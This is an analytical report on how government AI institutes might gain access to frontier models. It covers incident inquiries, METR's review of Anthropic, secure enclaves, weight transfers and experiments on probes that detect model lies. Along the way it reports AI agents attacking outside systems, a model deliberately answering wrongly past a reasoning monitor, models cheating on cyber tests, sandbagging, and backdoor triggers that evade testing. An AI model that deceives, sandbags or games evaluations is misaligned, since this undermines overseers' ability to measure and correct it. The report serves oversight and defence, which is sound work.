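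They could not query the research model that caused most of the trouble, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. They therefore couldn't run experiments such as giving the model only solvable tasks to see whether it still attacked. Their account of how the benchmark contributed is plausible and fits the transcripts, but nobody outside OpenAI has tested it by experiment.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the researchers had copies of Sol read most of them. Sol made errors that took some time to catch. It had also taken part in the incident, and the researchers couldn't rule out that it had misled them. In six days of work on this one incident, they used about $400,000 of API credits, which OpenAI provided free. That is more than 5 percent of the Australian institute's yearly budget.

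OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms, and it removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model. The researchers state that, apart from the removals they marked, OpenAI took out nothing else important to their conclusions. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also describes the main model as an internal prototype that it never intended to release. This is only partial confirmation, because OpenAI used the outside findings in its own analysis.

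### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had much more time at Anthropic, where it studied whether AI was speeding up the company's research. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes measurements from training, the computing used for it, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one. METR also interviewed about 15 employees.

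Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models itself. So METR inspected Anthropic's records rather than testing a model.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate from benchmark evidence alone ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

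Much of the remaining evidence is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the details could help other developers go faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know where evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR about what that evidence shows.

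OpenAI's redactions weakened the Hugging Face report less, probably because of its subject. An account of what agents did in one week in July may embarrass a company, but it is of little use to competitors. Measurements of how fast a company is improving its models are trade secrets. An institute should therefore expect to publish less from an inquiry into training than from one into an incident.

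The access still produced information that no outsider could have found. Anthropic had published a risk report in August and showed METR a private version. Publicly, the company said that AI had sped up its research a lot, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, according to Brinsa, it gave a central estimate of a factor of just under 2 and thought this more likely too high than too low, but called a speed-up of more than 2 plausible. One of its indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

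According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

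An institute could ask to make the same comparison. Two people could read the public and private versions of a risk report in a few days, without servers or access to a model. The institute could also ask to read METR's unredacted assessment under a confidentiality agreement. It would still depend on METR's choice of evidence, but its government would no longer have to rely on METR's judgment alone.

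Whether secret evidence is good enough is disputed. Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), written in a personal capacity, that talk of "auditing" developers is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and so no agreed standard for an auditor to apply. Cotra adds that researchers can develop such a standard only if they can see and criticise each other's evidence. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded after METR's assessment that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to speed up.

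Both arguments are persuasive here, since a report about dangerously fast progress could speed that progress up. Sharing the evidence confidentially with a few government institutes would address only part of Cotra's worry, because they couldn't do as much with it as a whole research field could.

### What outsiders might leak

Developers also worry about theft. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the think tank RUSI, draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. It matches six types of access, from sending queries to using the developer's computing infrastructure, against seven categories of risk.

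| Risk | For example |
|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone copies the weights |
| Capability reconstruction | Someone collects a model's answers and trains a cheaper imitation on them |
| Model manipulation | An evaluator with permission to fine-tune plants a hidden behaviour |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | A way round the safeguards reaches criminals |
| Accidental exposure | An evaluator saves confidential transcripts in a shared folder |
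| Credential compromise | A thief steals an evaluator's password or API key |
| Access persistence | An evaluator's account still works after the project ends |

Hurel and colleagues treat weaponization of a model as a possible result of these failures rather than an eighth category. They assign each remedy, whether technical, procedural or contractual, to the developer, the evaluator or both. The remedies follow standard security principles, such as giving people only the access they need, ending that access on a fixed date, and planning as though an attacker has already got in.

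The framework covers private evaluators and independent researchers, not government regulators, and Google supported the work. An institute can still use the list of risks, because a password stolen from a government evaluator does the same harm as one stolen from a private evaluator. But government access raises other questions, such as whether an intelligence agency might want the model for its own purposes.

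METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys in March and used up a lot of its credits. In May, attackers searched its systems for weaknesses and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive and called both incidents near-misses. An institute that holds secrets about unreleased models would be at least as attractive a target.

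### Working on site

Before an on-site inspection, the evaluators and the developer negotiate the questions, the dates, who may attend and what the developer may redact. The evaluators then work in the developer's offices, usually on its computers, and ask for records. The developer's staff find the records and explain how they produced them. The evaluators analyse the records, make follow-up requests and draft a report. The developer removes what it considers confidential, and the evaluators publish the rest with a statement of what is missing.

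The evaluators have to trust the developer to give them complete and genuine records. They can partly check this by comparing one set of records with another, as the Hugging Face investigators did. The developer, in turn, relies on the evaluators to keep what they learn confidential. The weights are relatively safe, since nobody needs to copy them, but evaluators will remember what they learn about the company's training methods, so a developer may want them to promise not to work for a competitor for some time afterwards.

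Inspection at a developer's offices can show evaluators things that no test of a model would reveal, including how the company monitors its own agents. In March 2026, METR published the results of three weeks of tests on parts of Anthropic's internal monitoring. In October it published the results of a similar exercise on OpenAI's monitoring, conducted with a Redwood researcher. Both exercises found several previously unknown weaknesses. The Medicare breach happened partly because OpenAI took weeks to notice what its agent had done, so an institute worried about a repeat should value this kind of inspection over another benchmark score.

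Secret tests are poorly suited to on-site work. If an evaluator types private test questions into a company computer, the company could record them and, deliberately or not, train its next model on them.

Anthropic has gone further by embedding evaluators in the company. In October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the team has six members, with company hardware, a place to work and almost the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis, but METR may still be unable to publish all its evidence. In the November assessment, METR was also free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that mattered.

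An embedded evaluator can notice a problem nobody had thought to ask about, whereas the Hugging Face investigators had to keep to seven questions. But she risks becoming dependent on the company. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no fees, and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. A national institute also has its own source of money, but any team that works on a company's computers, in its offices and at its invitation can't be entirely independent of it.

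Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is talking to Hugging Face and others. None of the organisations it names is a national institute. According to Chan and Huamani, Sam Altman of OpenAI has said he also supports the idea of giving evaluators employee-like access, so institutes could ask both companies for places.

Staffing may be the main obstacle for a small institute. A project the size of METR's would occupy 8 percent of the Japanese institute's 31 people for almost three months, in an office 8,000 kilometres away. Nationality is another obstacle. The American directive of June 2026 barred even Anthropic's own foreign employees from its best models, so it would have barred a visiting Japanese civil servant too. An institute could limit the effect of such a directive by sending people to inspect records, which doesn't require using a restricted model,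 although a stricter directive could cover records as well.

### Secure interfaces and enclaves

An institute can also examine a model's internals remotely if the developer builds an interface for it. In the simplest version, the evaluator sends a request such as "run these 500 prompts and return the activations from layer 40". The developer's servers process the request, so the weights never leave the company. But the developer can read every prompt, and the evaluator has to trust that the activations came from the right model.

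A secure enclave can hide each side's secrets from the other. An enclave is a closed-off part of a computer that keeps its memory encrypted, so that even the person running the machine can't read it. An evaluation would go roughly as follows:

1. The developer and the institute agree on a program that will run the tests, and both inspect its code. The code fixes exactly what may leave the enclave.
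2. The enclave's chip signs a statement containing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program. Each side checks that the hash matches the program it approved.
3. The developer sends the encrypted weights, with a key that only the approved program can use. The institute sends its test questions in the same way.
4. The program runs the questions through the model inside the enclave and releases only the agreed results.
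5. The program shuts down and erases the keys. Whoever owns the machine is left with encrypted files that it can't open.

Both sides now have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the approved program, but they need to trust each other much less. Because the institute can't see the weights, the developer could load a weaker model than the one it sells. The chip can include a hash of the weights in its signed statement, which proves that every test used the same model. The hash proves that customers get that model only if the servers that handle their requests produce the same one. If those servers don't produce a hash, the institute can send some of the same prompts through the public API and check whether the answers look alike.

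The agreed limit on results protects the weights quite well. If the program releases no more than 1 MB a day, an evaluator who hid pieces of a 1,000 GB model in the results would need a million days, or about 2,700 years, to extract all of it. The limit does not protect small secrets such as a system prompt or a successful jailbreak, which fit into a few kilobytes.

A tight limit also affects how an institute studies activations. Kimi K3, an open model with 93 layers and 7,168 activations per layer, produces about 1.3 MB of activations per token at two bytes per number. The activations for a thousand answers of 100 tokens each would take up about 133 GB. The institute could leave them in the enclave, train a probe for deception there, and take out only the probe for one layer (about 14 KB) and its error rates.

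The institute should insist on getting its transcripts. In the Network's joint exercise, staff had to read the transcripts of failed attempts to discover that a task named the wrong file. An enclave that released only scores would have hidden the mistake. Releasing the transcripts to the institute alone reveals little new, because they contain its own questions and the model's answers, which it would see through any ordinary API.

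Tests of agents are harder because the program has to include practice networks, software tools and perhaps several models at once. The longer the program, the harder it is for the developer to be sure that nothing in it secretly sends data out. A very large model also has to run across many chips, and there must be proof that each one is running the right software. A first trial should therefore probably use short questions and a probe rather than a 20-hour cyber attack.

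Nobody seems to have published results from an enclave evaluation of a large closed model, and as of January 2026 Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside white-box test of such a model through any interface. The grey-box tools developers have offered show that a developer can run this general kind of interface, but not that an enclave would be fast or reliable enough for a four-week evaluation of a frontier model.

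The European Commission's power to make a developer stop logging what evaluators do serves a similar purpose, but it protects the test questions only if the developer obeys. An enclave would make the questions technically difficult for the developer to read.

### Moving the weights to a government facility

No public agreement gives a national institute outside the United States the closed weights of a frontier model. The published agreements with Japan and Australia don't mention weights, nor do the published terms between Britain and Canada. The European Commission has the power to request weights but is not publicly known to have done so. A secret arrangement is possible, particularly in Britain, where the government refuses to discuss access, but there is no public evidence of one.

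A procedure for transferring weights has to be worked out from how institutes handle open-weight models and how governments handle other secrets. The developer's government would first have to allow the export. The developer's security staff would inspect the institute's building and computers. The developer would then send an encrypted copy of the weights and, separately, the key. The institute would load the model onto machines with no internet connection and check that it gave the answers the developer expected to some reference questions. CAISI did a similar check on GLM-5.2 when it reproduced the scores that Z.ai had reported. After the tests, the institute would erase everything in front of a witness.

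The developer would have to trust the institute almost completely, because it can't take back a copy of the weights the way it can cut off an API account. The institute would also have to trust that it received the current version and all the software needed to run it properly. A faulty setting could make the model look less capable than it is, and the institute might not know the model well enough to notice.

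In exchange, the institute could do everything it can do with an open model, and nobody could limit its queries or end the test early.

An institute that had the weights would still miss some things. The Hugging Face attack happened because OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents at once, on systems through which they could find one another. An institute running the same research model on a few servers would have been unlikely to see anything like it. The weights also don't include a product's filters or the developer's monitoring.

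The biggest drawback of transferring weights is the risk of theft. If every organisation holding a copy had an independent 5 percent chance each year of having it stolen, the yearly chance of at least one theft would be 5 percent with only the developer holding a copy and 43 percent (1 − 0.95^11) with ten institutes holding copies too. The 5 percent is invented, and the true increase might be smaller because developers already keep their models in more than one data centre. It could also be larger, since a new institute with 30 staff may be easier to steal from than a company with a large security department. Either way, one shared facility would carry less risk than ten national ones, and an enclave would carry less than both if someone can make it work.

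### Terms for a transfer

An agreement to transfer weights would need far more detail than the memoranda that institutes have signed so far.

- On security, the agreement names the building and the machines, bans any internet connection and lets the developer inspect without much notice. The institute reports a suspected theft within hours. The developer and the institute each hold half of the decryption key, so that neither can open a stored copy alone.
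- Named people with government clearance do the work, and no one enters the machine room alone. The developer accepts the institute's national clearance instead of running its own checks. Japan's institute, which is spread over several bodies, would have to decide which of them employs these people.
- The developer obtains an export licence before anything moves. The licence covers the facility, the nationality of every tester, and any altered versions of the model. It also settles what happens if Washington changes its mind after delivery, since the June directive came with no warning. Freezing the copy under seal would be better for the institute than immediate deletion, because it could resume if the order lasted only 18 days, as that one did.
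- The liability terms settle who pays if someone steals the model. The loss could run to billions of dollars, which no institute could cover from its own budget, so either its government guarantees the payment or the developer accepts a cap. The agreement also has to cover harm that the model causes during a test, since Mythos 5 took actions that affected outsiders while the British institute was testing it.
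- Before the institute buys or rents hardware, the developer tells it how large the model is and what software runs it. The institute can then work out the hosting costs in the same way as for an open-weight model, with extra memory if it wants to fine-tune. The developer lends an engineer for the first days.
- The list of permitted tests includes fine-tuning, reading and changing activations, and removing the model's refusals, since a secure API could handle most of the rest. The institute may not train other models on the outputs or let another agency use the model for its own operations. The second ban matters more for a government than for the private evaluators that RUSI studied.
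- Deletion has a fixed date and covers backups, temporary files and every fine-tuned copy. The institute keeps its transcripts, its results and a hash of the weights. Because deletion means that it can't repeat a test, the developer stores the original for, say, five years and agrees to make it available again if someone disputes the findings.

A developer is unlikely to accept all this for its newest model, but it might for a retired one, which is worth much less to a thief. Anthropic could start with the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that the British and American institutes tested in 2024. The British institute could compare its new results with its old ones to see what it had missed, and both sides would learn whether the locks, licences and deletion procedures work before trying them on a more dangerous model.

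## An experiment on whether more queries can replace access to internals

A developer that won't share the weights of even a retired model may still agree to a few thousand extra queries. Whether an institute should accept the queries instead depends on what it wants to find out. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argued that evaluators need internals because these allow stronger attacks, closer study of the model and fine-tuning. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (November 2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho tried to measure how much internals add and whether anything else can make up for not having them.

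### How the experiment works

Goyal and colleagues pick something that an auditor would want to know about a model, such as whether a reply is a lie. They train a small neural network, which they call a probe, to work it out from whatever the auditor could see. They then vary three resources:

- Access. The probe starts with only the model's output. It then gets the logits or log-probabilities, and then the activations of the model's hidden layers (the stages of its internal computation), one layer at a time, starting nearest the output.
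- The number of queries.
- The size of the probe, which stands in for the auditor's computing power.

The researchers train a probe for every combination of query count and hidden-layer access, score it on examples it hasn't seen, and draw contour lines through the combinations that score equally well. If one contour runs from "many queries, no hidden layers" to "few queries, one hidden layer", the auditor can use more queries in place of access to a hidden layer. If extra queries never lead to a better contour, they don't help the auditor.

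This experiment requires full access to the model and knowledge of the right answers, so an institute would have to run it on open-weight models and use the results to plan an audit. The scores are also lower bounds, because a better method might achieve more with the same resources.

When the probe estimates a quantity, its score is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between its estimates and the true values. If it estimates 0.10 and 0.30 for two models whose true values are 0.15 and 0.28, its errors are 0.05 and 0.02, and the MAE is 0.035.

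When the probe sorts replies into two kinds, its performance is measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen lie a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest reply. Suppose two lies score 0.9 and 0.6, and two honest replies score 0.7 and 0.2. The lie scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a lie and an honest reply, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

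An AUROC can sound better than it is. Suppose an institute will accept false alarms on 1 percent of honest replies, and that the scores of lies and of honest replies follow bell curves of equal width. The share of lies it catches is then

Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC) − 2.33)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.90 means catching about 30 percent of lies, and 0.98 means catching about 72 percent.

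### Fairness gaps

A fairness gap is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a lender's model approves 60 percent of men and 45 percent of women, the gap is 0.15.

Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data, rewarding or penalising the gap so that it varied widely across them. Each classifier takes five numbers, one of which marks the group, and outputs yes or no. The probe received 4 to 100 queries, half from each group, along with an unseen classifier's answers, and estimated that classifier's gap.

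More queries lowered the MAE by 0.04 to 0.10 for probes with at least 10,000 parameters. A larger probe lowered it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More access lowered it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

It makes sense that queries matter most here, since the gap depends only on the model's outputs and an institute can estimate it by comparing the two groups' averages. With 100 queries split evenly between the groups, the standard error of the gap is at most 0.10, and with 10,000 it is at most 0.01. An institute checking a hiring tool for discrimination should therefore ask for a higher query limit rather than use its bargaining power to get access to activations.

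The benefit of computing power is less convincing. In the main version of the test, the probe's input included the distance between every pair of queries (4,950 distances for 100 queries). The smallest probes had to pass all of these through layers one or two neurons wide. An auditor who compared averages instead would need almost no computing power.

In theory, the developer's cooperation can also replace some of an auditor's queries. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) describes a scheme in which the two sides publicly choose one sample, the developer runs the model on all of it once, and auditors then check the claimed result. To detect a discrepancy of size *g*, the sample must contain about 1/*g*² records, but each auditor needs only about 1/*g* evaluations. For *g* = 0.01, ignoring constant factors, the developer evaluates 10,000 records and each auditor evaluates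 100. Ten institutes could check the same figure with about 1,000 evaluations in total.

### Substituted answers

When an auditor sends a model an awkward input, the developer could secretly run a different input and report that result. Goyal and colleagues simulated this with 1,500 small classifiers. For each input, they chose a substitute that was as similar as possible but produced the opposite answer with about the same confidence. They gave the probe the original input and the reported response, and tested whether it could detect if the two belonged together.

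The AUROC stayed at about 0.50 with only the yes-or-no answer, regardless of the number of queries (1 to 1,400 per classifier) or the size of the probe. On average across those settings, the logit added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. The layer nearest the input probably helps because it retains input details that later layers lose.

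The probe detected substitution much more easily in another version of the experiment, where the researchers used the most similar input with the opposite answer, without matching the confidence. These substitutes lay close to the point where the classifier changes its answer, so their logits were near zero, and the logit alone was enough to detect them almost perfectly.

The 0.50 result is weaker evidence against black-box testing than it seems. The extra queries in this test were training examples from other classifiers, and the probe always used a single answer from the suspect classifier. A classifier the probe wasn't trained on could give either answer, so a single answer is uninformative. A real institute could compare many answers from the same model, or repeat some questions through an ordinary customer account to check whether the answers match.

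In the test, the developer also passed on the real activations from the substitute input. A determined developer could instead try to forge activations that fit the original input. Goyal and colleagues expect this to be harder than flipping an answer, which seems right, but they didn't test it. A secure enclave would address the problem more directly, because an approved program inside it would feed the institute's own questions to the model.

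Both tests used tiny models. Each classifier had 865 parameters, and the auditor's largest probe in the fairness test had 200,000, about 230 times as many. An institute testing a frontier model would instead have a network smaller than the model. The results help show which kinds of question depend on outputs and which on internals, but the exact numbers probably don't carry over.

### Lies told on instruction

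For the last test, Goyal and colleagues used four open-weight language models: Mistral Small 3.1 (24B), Gemma 3 (27B), Llama 3.3 (70B) and Qwen 2.5 (72B). The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, a public collection of honest and dishonest replies. A user asks whether a statement is true, such as "Bishkek is a name of a city", and the system prompt instructs the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right.

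The probe received the question and the reply but not the system prompt. At higher levels of access, it also received eight numbers summarising the log-probabilities, and then the activations of up to six layers. The table gives the average AUROC for the largest probe over the four models and 64 runs.

| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 1,000 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
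| Text only | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Text and log-probabilities | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| The same, plus one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| The same, plus all six layers | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

On average, 3,000 transcripts without a hidden layer gave slightly worse results (0.90) than 100 transcripts with one (0.92). The best results required both many transcripts and a hidden layer. Nearly all the benefit of the six hidden layers came from the one nearest the output.

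The average hides large differences between models, though:

| Model | 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layer | 100 transcripts, one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Gemma | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Llama | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Qwen | 0.88 | 0.98 |

On Mistral, 1,000 transcripts are enough to replace access to the layer. On Gemma, the extra transcripts and the layer are equally useful. On Qwen, 3,000 transcripts fall far short of the layer, and Qwen accounts for most of the layer's average advantage. An institute that used Mistral to estimate how many transcripts can replace the layer, then negotiated over a model like Qwen, would give up access to the layer for far too few transcripts.

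Results from even 3,000 transcripts may understate what more data could do. Each statement appears in several transcripts, so the 3,000 cover only about 300 different statements per model, and the largest samples mostly repeat the same facts.

The contour plots are also optimistic, because they show the best of 64 runs, as scored on the test data. On Mistral, with text only and a smaller probe, the average run scored 0.78 and the best scored 0.81. An institute with one set of transcripts should expect a score closer to the average.

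Computing power hardly mattered. A probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035, and logistic regression, which just adds up weighted inputs, did about as well as the neural networks. Any institute could afford to run the four models over all of their roughly 20,800 transcripts, which took 2.4 GPU-hours, or about $5 at the $2 an hour that Hyperstack charged for H100s in July.

### New kinds of lies

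A government is unlikely to worry about a model that lies about Bishkek when told to, so Goyal and colleagues tried the same probes, without retraining them, on three other kinds of lies. In the first, a user states a harmful purpose and asks whether the model knows the answer to a hazardous question, and the model falsely says no. In the second, the model answers a multiple-choice question differently than it does when the user has no harmful purpose. In the third, the model describes its character as the opposite of what it usually claims.

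With the most data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar lies to 0.67 on the new ones. Under the bell-curve assumption above, and with the same 1 percent false alarm rate, an institute would catch about 83 percent of the familiar lies but only about 4 percent of the new ones.

The table shows how AUROC changed between text-only and full access, with 3,000 transcripts. Liars' Bench doesn't have every kind of lie for every model.

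| Kind of lie | Llama | Mistral | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks a different letter | 0.41 → 0.49 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.53 → 0.74 | – |
| Denies knowing the answer | 0.54 → 0.56 | 0.41 → 0.68 | 0.63 → 0.87 | – |
| Misdescribes itself | 0.73 → 0.81 | – | – | 0.65 → 0.79 |

Full access beat text alone in every case, but it sometimes did worse than log-probabilities. On the multiple-choice lies, Llama scored 0.57 with log-probabilities and 0.49 with full access, and Mistral fell from 0.56 to 0.47. More transcripts didn't help much. With full access, the average on new lies rose from 0.695 with 100 transcripts to 0.701 with 300, then fell to 0.668 with 3,000.

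Even Qwen's 0.87 overstates how well the probe detects lies. Every lie in that test is a denial, while many of the honest replies are not, so a probe can score well just by flagging denials. When the researchers kept only the replies that denied knowledge, both honest and dishonest, Qwen's score fell to 0.62.

Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes partly learned to recognise the instruction to lie. That fits the design, because although the probe never saw the system prompt, the model had read it, and its activations could carry a trace of the instruction. In the multiple-choice and denial tests, nobody told the model to lie, so its activations contained no such trace.

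Britain's AI Security Institute had found a similar drop in June. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's sex, and checked the models' written reasoning for signs that they held the belief. They scored detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, where guessing scores 0.5. Detectors based on activations or log-probabilities had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85 on lies that a prompt asked for, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the models trained to lie.

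More varied training data may solve this problem. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts of 28 types. These probes worked much better on new kinds of lies, including most of the hidden-goal denials they were tested on. Adding more transcripts about cities and chemical elements would probably not have had the same effect.

### What to ask a developer for

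An institute that wants to know how often a model does something visible, such as refusing harmful requests in Malay, should ask for more queries. Each refusal appears in the output, so access to activations would add little.

To test whether a model means what it says, the institute should ask for activations from one layer near the output, and should collect many kinds of lies before it collects many examples of one kind. One layer is a much smaller request than "white-box access" suggests. Goyal and colleagues averaged each layer's activations over the whole reply and compressed them into 256 numbers. At two bytes per number, one layer's data for 3,000 replies comes to about 1.5 MB. The developer could do the averaging and compressing itself, so that the raw activations never leave its servers. An enclave that released only 1 MB a day could supply the data in two days.

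Log-probabilities are a less demanding second choice. They added only about 0.04 to the AUROC on familiar lies but held up better than activations on some unfamiliar ones. Hollinsworth and colleagues also found that a signal from log-probabilities did as well as their probe at distinguishing false denials of a hidden goal from true ones (a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908).

An institute can't count on getting log-probabilities from an ordinary account. According to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Anthropic's Claude has never returned them, Google withdrew them from Gemini starting with 3.0 Pro, and OpenAI cut the number of tokens covered at each step from 20 to 5. Five may not be enough to repeat the experiment exactly, because two of its eight summary numbers measure how widely the model spread its probability over all possible tokens. In the agreement,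 the institute should therefore ask the developer either to provide the full distribution or to calculate those two numbers.

The institute should also ask for the model's written reasoning, which Goyal and colleagues didn't include. In the Cooney and colleagues study, another model that read the reasoning scored 0.82 on the models trained to lie, well above every probe. The comparison favored this method, because the researchers had kept only lies that showed up in the reasoning. When GPT-6 Astra gave wrong answers deliberately, OpenAI's monitor of its written reasoning missed most of them. This is a good reason to get both the reasoning and a layer of activations, since a model that can control what it writes may have less control over its activations.

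The number of queries needed to match access to internals differs so much between models that a short pilot would be sensible before either side commits. The developer could supply the activations from one layer for 100 labelled transcripts, and the institute could run a probe on them and compare the result with what it gets from thousands of ordinary queries. The test should include kinds of lies that the probe wasn't trained on. If the activations add nothing, the institute can ask for something else instead.

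A developer could reasonably cite the diminishing returns to argue that, for familiar kinds of lies, an institute will never need more than one layer. But none of the three tests measured a dangerous capability, such as breaking into a network or helping someone make a pathogen. To measure those, an institute wants a helpful-only model, fine-tuning, and more attempts with more computing per attempt, none of which Goyal and colleagues varied.

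An institute could extend the earlier work by taking an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3, making a helpful-only copy, and giving both versions the same hacking tasks with 1, 10 or 100 attempts each. If the ordinary version solved as many tasks as the helpful-only copy after 100 attempts, the institute could accept more queries as a substitute on that kind of task. If it still solved fewer, the institute would have a concrete reason to insist on access to the helpful-only version.

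## Which assurance claims each kind of access supports

An institute negotiating for access to queries, activations or a helpful-only model first has to decide which claims it wants to make after the evaluation. The table lists six claims a government might want, starting with the easiest to support. The claim that the deployed model is the one tested comes last because every finding about a product on sale depends on it.

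| Claim | Least access needed | Main assumption | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can do X | Black-box; a helpful-only version if safeguards block the task | The task really requires X | The model cheated or had seen the answer in training |
| A safeguard failed on these inputs | An ordinary API account | The reply was really harmful | An expert finds the reply useless, or nobody can reproduce it |
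| The failure rate on a defined set of uses is below a bound | An ordinary API account with enough queries | The test inputs are a fair sample, and the model treats them like real use | Evaluation awareness, near-duplicate prompts or missed failures |
| The model cannot do X | A helpful-only version, fine-tuning and several weeks | The evaluators' methods would have brought X out | Sandbagging, or a later user with better tools |
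| The model has no hidden objective | No known access is enough; weights and training data help | Methods that find planted objectives also find accidental ones | An objective of a kind nobody looked for |
| The deployed model is the one tested | A copy of the weights, or signed proof from the servers that customers use | The check covers ordinary customers' requests | The developer sends some requests to another model |

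### One success or one failure

An evaluator needs only one genuine success to show that a model can do a task. Mythos Preview completed a previously unsolved cyber range in 3 of 10 attempts, and the 7 failures don't weaken the claim that it can complete the range. Black-box access is enough to show this kind of capability, though the institute needs a helpful-only version of the model if safeguards block the task.

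Someone also has to read the transcript of a successful run. The British institute found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a high score may mean only that a model found a way around the task.

It is just as simple to show that a safeguard failed. An annotator in Nairobi with an ordinary account can send a request in Kiswahili, receive harmful instructions and publish the result. The developer may reply that the instructions wouldn't work, which an expert would have to judge. It may also reply that it has since fixed the problem, but that doesn't change the finding.

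The annotator should report how many times she tried a prompt, because a model can refuse it once and answer it the next time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found this in every model it tested, even with the prompt and settings fixed, and warns against relying on three samples or fewer. If a prompt gets a harmful answer 10 percent of the time, all three attempts will look safe 73 percent of the time (0.9^3).

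### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a model fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To get a 95 percent upper bound, an institute finds the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is close to 3/*n* for large *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that drug regulators use the same "rule of three" when nobody in a trial has had a particular side effect. Such a trial doesn't show that the drug never causes the side effect.

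After 1,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3 percent. An institute can estimate the number of failures in use by multiplying the failure rate by the expected number of uses, as *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) does. If people use the model 10 million times, these results are compatible with about 30,000 failures.

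| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Possible failures in 10 million uses | Chance of missing a trigger found in 1 of 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 295,000 | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 30,000 | 99.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 3,000 | 90.5% |
| 100,000 | 0.0030% | 300 | 36.8% |
| 300,000 | 0.0010% | 100 | 5.0% |

The last column concerns a model that misbehaves only when a prompt contains a rare trigger. If the trigger appears in 1 of 100,000 test prompts, a test of 10,000 prompts will miss it about 90 percent of the time. A deliberate backdoor would be even harder to find. Whoever planted it would choose a phrase that testers are unlikely ever to type, so a larger test wouldn't help.

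A test with one failure is still useful, since one failure in 1,000 trials gives an upper bound of about 0.47 percent on the failure rate. The institute should also allow for failures that its judge missed. If the judge catches only 70 percent of harmful answers and flags none in 1,000, the upper bound rises from 0.3 percent to 0.43 percent (0.3 divided by 0.7).

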